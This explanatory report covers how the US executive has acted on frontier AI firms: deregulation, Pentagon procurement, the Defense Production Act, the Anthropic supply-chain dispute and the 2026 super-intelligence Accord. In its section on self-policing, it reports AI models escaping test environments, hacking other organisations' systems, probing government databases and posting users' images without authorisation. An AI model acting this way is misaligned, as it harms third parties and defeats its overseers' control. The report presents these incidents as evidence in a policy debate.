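# Government Intervention in Frontier AI Firms: Deregulation, Procurement and Executive Pressure

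## Background: how a national executive can act on an AI firm

Frontier AI firms train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, describes their products as the most advanced foundation models, meaning models that developers train on very large datasets and customers can put to many uses. The executive, which consists of the president or prime minister, the ministers and their departments, carries out government policy. Legislatures write the statutes and courts interpret them. Disputes between presidents and AI firms tend to concern this division of powers, because an executive often wants something from a firm that no statute plainly lets it demand.

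### Why governments care about these firms

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Defense Department and national security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each.

Advanced cyber capabilities give governments a further reason to intervene. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model named Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model can help both defenders and intruders, so a government wants early access and worries about who will get it next. Developers' safeguards do not remove that worry. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving, but that it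 had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The firms have also quickly become large businesses. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (a yearly figure projected from current sales) at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. Even if the Pentagon had paid out its whole $200 million in one year, it would have been less than half of one percent of the May figure. Spending on this scale gives a government little leverage over such a firm.

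The government also has few alternative suppliers. By May 2026, the White House saw Anthropic, a company it had been fighting, as both a risk and a necessity (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The Pentagon had meanwhile signed agreements with other suppliers for its classified networks. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026) gave the number as seven but listed eight, and *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) also gave eight. But the eight include the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud and database company Oracle, so fewer than eight train competing frontier models.

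### The instruments

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (June 2026) named export controls, voluntary testing and procurement (government purchasing) as the building blocks of American policy on AI firms. A national executive can also use other tools, and the table gives the US versions of the full set.

| Instrument | Legal basis | What it can force | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing rules | The president's power to revoke earlier orders; administrative law for agency regulations | Nothing; it frees firms from duties | A later president; Congress; courts, where an agency repeals a regulation |
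| Buying | Procurement statutes and the contract itself | Terms of use, on firms that want the sale | The firm, by declining; Congress, through budgets and procurement law |
| Excluding a supplier | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removal of a firm's products from the contracts and systems the statutes cover | Federal courts; Congress |
| Controlling exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Commerce Department regulations | A licence before foreigners may have a named item | Congress; courts only narrowly, because the act exempts most decisions from ordinary administrative review |
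| Asking for commitments | None needed | Nothing | The firm, by refusing; Congress, by legislating instead |
| Taking a financial share | Spending statutes, including Title III of the Defense Production Act | Only the rights that the firm agrees to sell | Congress, through appropriations and limits on equity; the firm's owners |
| Compelling supply | Title I of the Defense Production Act | Acceptance of defence orders, ahead of other customers | Congress, through the act's expiry date; courts |
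| Private pressure ("jawboning") | None | Nothing by law; it works through the threat of other instruments | Courts, if officials punish a firm for its speech; Congress, through hearings |

Officials can combine informal pressure with statutory powers. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to demand that the company lift its limits on military use. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials at the meeting threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act. The conversation itself had no legal force, and the officials' leverage came from the two sets of statutes behind these threats.

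The Defense Production Act (DPA) appears twice in the table. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) sets out the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and to fill them first. Title III pays for loans, purchases and other aid to expand production. Title VII includes a power to obtain information from businesses. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president can therefore use the DPA to get a company's output ahead of other customers, but not to take over the company.

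How far Title I applies to software is unsettled. A Lawfare analysis of the February threat concluded that the answer depends entirely on what the government demands. An order for a product the firm already sells resembles the orders the act has always covered. But an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that forcing Anthropic to remove either safety limits from its model or ethical restrictions from its contract would be "without precedent".

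Congress controls the Defense Production Act (DPA) mainly by making most of it temporary. It has renewed the act at least 53 times and let it lapse in October and November 2025. The latest extension came in a stopgap budget law that President Trump signed in September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the many programmes the law covers. A longer renewal bill would confine Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would also limit equity investments, in response to the Trump White House's practice of buying stakes in companies instead of relying only on grants and loans, as described in Gillman's *House Defense Production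 Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026).

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The same requirement applies if the document is called a proclamation or a memorandum.

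A president can tell agencies what to buy, what to stop using and which rules to reconsider, provided the instruction stays within existing law. To make a private company file a report, delay a release or hand over a model, a president needs a statute that lets the government require it. Without one, the president can only request cooperation, as Trump did in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review in which developers give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order's text rules out licensing or preclearance.

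The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. President Truman, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Later courts have relied on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to Congress. Presidents have the most power when they act with Congress's authorisation, express or implied. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, they are in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances. They have the least power when they act against Congress's will, because they can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit. Truman's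 seizure fell into this last category because Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle labour disputes in 1947 and had chosen other procedures.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so a president must either act where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, or rely on an older statute written for steel, weapons or exports. Relying on an older statute is safer, but the question for a court then becomes whether that statute covers a language model.

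A company that objects usually sues the agency, not the president. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts review agency decisions, does not apply to the president, but judges can set aside an agency's actions carrying out a president's order. Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk this way. Congress can pass a statute that overrides an order based on power Congress delegated, or it can try to withhold funding, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* notes. It cannot directly revoke an order based on a power that belongs to the president alone.

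Executive orders give companies little protection. The president who signed an order can revoke it, as can any later president. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, orders generally give private parties no right to sue. If an administration ignored its own order banning the licensing of AI models, a developer would probably have to sue under some other law.

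### The starting point: 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House began by asking. On 21 July 2023 it announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, holds eight of them. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
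- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish their systems' capabilities and limits;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

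The document contains no deadlines or penalties. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as a bridge to government action and says an executive order was on its way.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed agencies, but Section 4.2 also applied to companies. In it, the president directed the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The term roughly means a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Such a company had to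 tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, were connected by fast links and could in theory perform a combined 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

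Section 4.2 did not require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, remarked that Biden had taken the authority for testing and reporting rules from a Cold War law on national defence. Title VII's power to obtain information gave that reading some support, though this power is much narrower than a power to license.

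Voluntary testing also continued. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the test results public and did not cover every frontier firm. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. Requests to companies continued under his administration. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also consists of promises. They cover internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

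### Four positions

Supporters of a light-touch policy want the executive to remove rules and otherwise leave AI firms alone. Some also want it to clear away state laws, which is the aim of an order Trump signed in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Others see the government as a customer and hold that no vendor should decide how an elected government uses what it buys. Hegseth told Congress, as quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, that Amodei "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". A third group wants published rules and objects to decisions made firm by firm. Like Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, who was commenting on the threats to Anthropic, they worry that blacklisting one company shows all the others what officials are willing to do to get their way. A fourth group wants the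 public to own part of the frontier firms, or the state to be able to compel them to supply it.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to apply AI to science (insideHPC, *Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported CAISI's new partners.

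| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI leadership | Federal Register |
| July 2025 | Four AI companies sign Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each | Congressional Research Service |
| October–November 2025 | Most of the Defense Production Act lapses, until Congress renews it | Congressional Research Service |
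| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws | Federal Register |
| December 2025 | The Energy Department announces Genesis Mission agreements with 24 organisations | insideHPC |
| January 2026 | Hegseth directs that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | Lawfare |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms | Bloomberg Law |
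| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces a supply-chain-risk designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic files two lawsuits | Congressional Research Service |
| 26 March 2026 | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation and Trump's directive | Congressional Research Service |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with Anthropic's rivals | NTD |
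| 5 May 2026 | News outlets report that Google, Microsoft and xAI will give CAISI early access to models | Washington Examiner |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models | Congressional Research Service |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump issues a memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11 | Congressional Research Service |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public | Congressional Research Service |
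| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Congressional Research Service |
| 27 August 2026 | The California judge strikes down the Section 3252 designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 3 September 2026 | Trump signs a stopgap budget law that also extends defence production powers | The Trucker |
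| 25 September 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds the Section 4713 designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign the Accord | IANS |
| 11 December 2026 | Funding under the stopgap law is due to run out | The Trucker |

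## The case for leaving AI firms alone

Supporters of a light-touch policy think existing law covers most of what could go wrong with AI, such as fraud or hacking, and that special rules for the models would do more harm than they prevent. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made this case inside the White House as Trump's AI "czar" until his temporary appointment ran out. Vice President J.D. Vance and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, share this view. Outside government, its advocates include the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm finances election campaigns on AI policy, and Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank.

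### The arguments

Much of the case rests on competition with China. Trump opened his December 2025 order on state laws, as printed in the Federal Register, by claiming that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains". He ranks outpacing China above growing public concern about the technology, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The argument is that the American lead is short, so if a review delays a release by several months, American firms lose that time while Chinese firms carry on. Cruz also argues that the United States came to lead the internet economy because Washington mostly left it alone in the 1990s.

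The strength of the argument from competition with China depends on how long a rule delays firms. It is a strong reason to oppose licensing, which could delay a release for months, but a much weaker reason to oppose disclosure. The reporting duty in Biden's Executive Order 14110 required no such wait, yet Trump still repealed it.

Rules can also protect the largest firms from competition. Many compliance costs are fixed, so an audit team that would be a minor expense for Anthropic could take up a large part of a start-up's budget. Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that executives who call for regulation stand to gain from a government-protected cartel. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that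 companies could use safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

In September 2026 the largest firms asked for rules. Anthropic's Amodei called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside the labs, and OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, treats these requests as an attempt to capture the regulator. But executives alarmed by their own models would ask for the same things, so the requests alone don't show the motive. A legislator can also exempt small firms by setting a threshold, as Biden did for the reporting duty. And incumbents can do well without formal rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to discuss oversight of frontier models.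 Smaller labs complained that Washington was keeping its rulebook private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Those who would leave AI firms alone also fear that voluntary schemes will turn into licensing. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains how a voluntary promise can become a requirement without anyone planning it. Customers copy it into contracts, courts and insurers start to treat it as ordinary care, and legislators base their bills on what the industry already does. In 2023, Biden followed the companies' promises with compulsory reporting within months, which fits this pattern.

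Nobody has yet shown that the pattern leads to licensing. Biden went no further than reporting requirements. Sacks stopped an earlier draft of Trump's order on reviewing frontier models by calling the president, and the version issued in June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models ten days later, it used export law, not the voluntary review. Still, a later president could delete the disclaimer as easily as Trump wrote it, and Trump himself had already partly reversed course. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

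Finally, developers understand their models better than officials do. Their engineers watch training runs and can change a safeguard within a day, whereas an agency may hear of a problem months later and lack the staff to interpret it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants regulation sector by sector, according to MeriTalk. That would leave a medical product, for instance, to people who know medicine. The companies' own conduct in 2026 has tested this argument harder than the other three.

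### Clearing away federal rules

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Order 14110, through Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden's orders. Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it, and Trump addressed that three days later in Order 14179. Section 5, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and his national security adviser to review every policy, regulation and directive that agencies had adopted because of Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The advisers also had 180 days to write a plan.

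The Trump administration produced America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* summarises its three aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan assigns tasks to agencies and places no duties on companies. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry* reported that Trump signed three orders alongside the plan, on exporting American AI, on ideological bias in the models that the government uses, and on building data infrastructure. The bias order fits poorly with a policy of leaving firms alone, since it sets conditions on the output of models sold to the government.

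The FTC offers the clearest example of the plan at work. The plan directed the agency to review investigations begun under Biden and to seek changes to any past order that would "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose tool writes customer reviews. The FTC had originally complained that a business could use the tool to produce fake reviews. Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner, had objected that this was a theory about what customers might do. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, it was unusual for the agency to act without a petition from Rytr.

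Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FTC now does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products' abilities. That is close to the camp's ideal, in which the government punishes deception and leaves the technology alone.

Rytr is not a frontier firm, though, and frontier firms had few federal AI duties that deregulation could lift. After Trump removed the reporting requirement, most of the AI-specific rules that worried them were state laws.

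### The campaign against state laws

Supporters first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and Cruz took up the idea in the Senate, but on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that an attempt to put the ban into a defence bill also failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, in which he complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

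A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump gave federal agencies several indirect ways to attack one.

The Justice Department had to create a litigation task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in federal court, and it did so in January 2026. The task force's lawyers can argue, among other things, that federal regulations pre-empt, or override, a state law. Even a victory would usually strike down only one law in one state.

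The Commerce Department had to publish a list of state laws that it considers onerous and refer suitable ones to the task force. The task force's lawyers use the list to decide whom to sue, and other officials use it to decide which states to deny money, though being listed does not make a law invalid.

The money comes from a federal broadband programme. States had about $21 billion left over after paying to build networks, according to an estimate in Mondaq. Under the order, a state whose law conflicts with Trump's policy can lose its share unless it agrees not to enforce that law during the grant period. This could influence a state legislature before anyone goes to court. But in February 2026 the Commerce Department was still holding a public session on how states might use the money, and states did not know whether they would receive it.

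The approach has a gap, because a claim that federal regulations override a state law needs a federal regulation that conflicts with that law, and Trump had spent 2025 removing federal AI rules. To help fill the gap, the order required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".

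The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Moriarty finds no serious argument in it that federal law overrides the state laws, but he does find a fairly aggressive theory of when the FTC may act against AI companies. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that firms that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement. The threat therefore falls on companies rather than states, and a developer could face federal action for obeying state law, even though the order was meant to lighten its burden.

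Colorado has repealed the order's main target, a state law that required measures against discrimination by AI systems. According to Moriarty, the replacement uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for bias. Supporters of the order can welcome this outcome, but it came from the state's lawmakers, not from the FTC's theory.

The camp wants state AI laws overridden across the board, which only Congress can do and the December order could not. In 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It would override state AI laws, create no new regulator and protect intellectual property and free speech, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The same Congress had already rejected overriding state AI laws twice, and it had not enacted the framework when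 AGORA recorded the document in July.

### The Accord as an alternative to regulation

In September 2026 the administration put self-regulation in writing. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th. The text, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces from the White House's post, describes four "layers of controls and audits" for every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

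1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
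4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the promises AI firms made under Biden in 2023.

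Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". At the Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with other questions still open. The Accord fits most of the arguments for leaving AI firms alone, because no company has to wait for permission and the people who know the models run the controls.

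The Accord fits the argument about incumbents much less well. AI Central points out that the large labs already have safety teams and outside evaluations, and that the Accord expects it may one day make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so, smaller rivals would have to meet a standard that the market leaders had written to fit their own organisations, as critics of regulation had warned.

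A more serious objection is that these companies had failed to police themselves in the months before the signing, which gives reason to doubt that they would do so after it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In July a large number of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's agents had also probed government databases for months, including Australia's national healthcare system.

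Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves, that hacking is already illegal, and that the Accord's first layer deals with this problem. But the incidents still weaken the claim that firms know the risks best. According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. Basu also describes a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Some people inside the firm apparently knew of the risks, but their warnings did not prevent the hacking.

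An independent board committee could help with ignored warnings, if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive. The Accord's four layers do not include a duty to tell the government or the public when something goes wrong.

### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

The Accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the team that negotiates security agreements with foreign investors objects that the companies only "believe" that each firm "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they agree to hold regular meetings. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the signatories also state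 near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but they do not define what "this" requires in practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can therefore decide how much oversight they get.

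Some dates followed on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
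| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The schedule makes the Accord easier to check, because it sets 1 January as the date when a company should have an auditor. It also casts some doubt on AI Central's claim that every signatory already operated all four layers. It does not settle the harder questions of what the auditor must examine and whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

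Supporters of light-touch policy can point to existing law as a substitute for penalties. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could bring a case against a company that publicly promises controls and then fails to adopt them. Arnold & Porter add that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's broken promise amounted to a material misstatement to investors. Neither route needs a new statute, and both fit the FTC's approach after Rytr.

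A deception case needs a claim specific enough to be false. A promise to hire an auditor by a fixed date meets that test better than a claim to have "robust internal controls". The payments may also be too small to deter a large AI firm. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms paid a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI marketing service. Anthropic takes in that much about every ten minutes, at the sales rate it gave in May. A company that later violates an FTC order can also face civil penalties, but the agency must first decide to bring the case.

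On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contained their agents and what they told the public. According to AI Central, the agency plans to demand documents and compel executives to testify. This is good evidence that officials can pursue AI firms without new AI rules. It is less clear whether current law applies to a company whose model did something that no employee intended.

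### A new name and a task force

On the day of the Accord, Trump signed Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Trump explained that the technology is "not artificial", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order imposes nothing on companies, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The only part that could matter gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, every law that uses the term would cover a different set of products.

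On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to deliver a report, so the report would be due around mid-February 2027. The subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

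Clayton prefers to work with the industry. He has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In early October his group had no role in enforcing the Accord. By 3 December its members were setting dates with the signatories. They had also told AI labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Under its charter, the task force will also consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. This is still far from licensing, but supporters of leaving AI firms alone have warned about this kind of drift from promises to duties, and it is happening under a president who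 agrees with them.

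## The case for government control over how it uses what it buys

Pete Hegseth and his allies are concerned with what happens when the government is an AI firm's customer, though they do not object to deregulating these firms. A developer usually sells its model with a usage policy, which lists things customers may not do with it. Hegseth holds that no such policy should bind a military that already has to obey the law. In November 2026, as Foretek (2026) reported, a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon in its court fight with Anthropic, citing the company's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world.

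### Why the buyer should decide

The case starts with accountability for military decisions. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress can question the secretary and cut the department's budget. A software executive faces none of these checks. In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (June 2026), Trump attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A vendor that can forbid a type of operation can overrule that chain without being part of it. If an operation fails because planners lacked a tool, the secretary has to explain the failure to Congress and the vendor doesn't. On this view, an AI developer should have no more say over how the military uses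 its product than a shipyard has over where the navy sends a destroyer.

The comparison works better for some restrictions than for others. A developer often keeps running and updating its model after the sale, and it may know better than the customer where the model fails. If it warns that the model can't be trusted to pick targets unaided, that is like an aircraft maker stating a maximum speed, which nobody regards as interference with the air force. But a ban on domestic surveillance may restrict something the model does well. Such a ban is a judgement about public policy, which elected officials can fairly claim is theirs to make.

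Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Staff may have built their plans around a model, and the vendor might then cut off access in the middle of an operation, or the model might decline a request because its developer trained it to. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this concern about reliability when it upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

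But Hegseth's worry about reliability is mainly about vendors. Models can be unreliable in ways other than refusing requests, and he tolerates some of these. In a Pentagon strategy memo, he told officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves testers less than a month to learn how each one behaves.

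Supporters add that the law already limits what the state may do. The Constitution restricts searches, statutes govern surveillance, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians. On this view, a vendor's limits would either repeat the law or add to it, and adding to the law is Congress's job. Trump's June memorandum also rules out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" by national security agencies. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the assurances about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

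The weak point in this argument is that the executive writes some of the limits itself. A defence secretary can change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, without Congress, and Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. Government lawyers are also the first to judge whether a secret programme is lawful, and a court may never hear of it. The word "lawful" therefore protects people well where Congress or the courts have set a clear limit, but much less where the only rule is the department's own.

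### How the government buys a frontier model

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its contract as a two-year prototype agreement. Each company may receive less than the $200 million ceiling. Most ordinary procurement rules don't apply to prototype agreements, so the government and the company have to negotiate many of the terms, including any use restrictions.

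Before staff can use a model, an official has to grant an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that the security risks on a particular network are acceptable. For classified work, the model has to run inside a network cut off from the public internet. Hegseth regards slow approvals as an obstacle, and in the January memo he ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. He also planned to offer leading models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, at every level of classification, through a platform called GenAI.mil.

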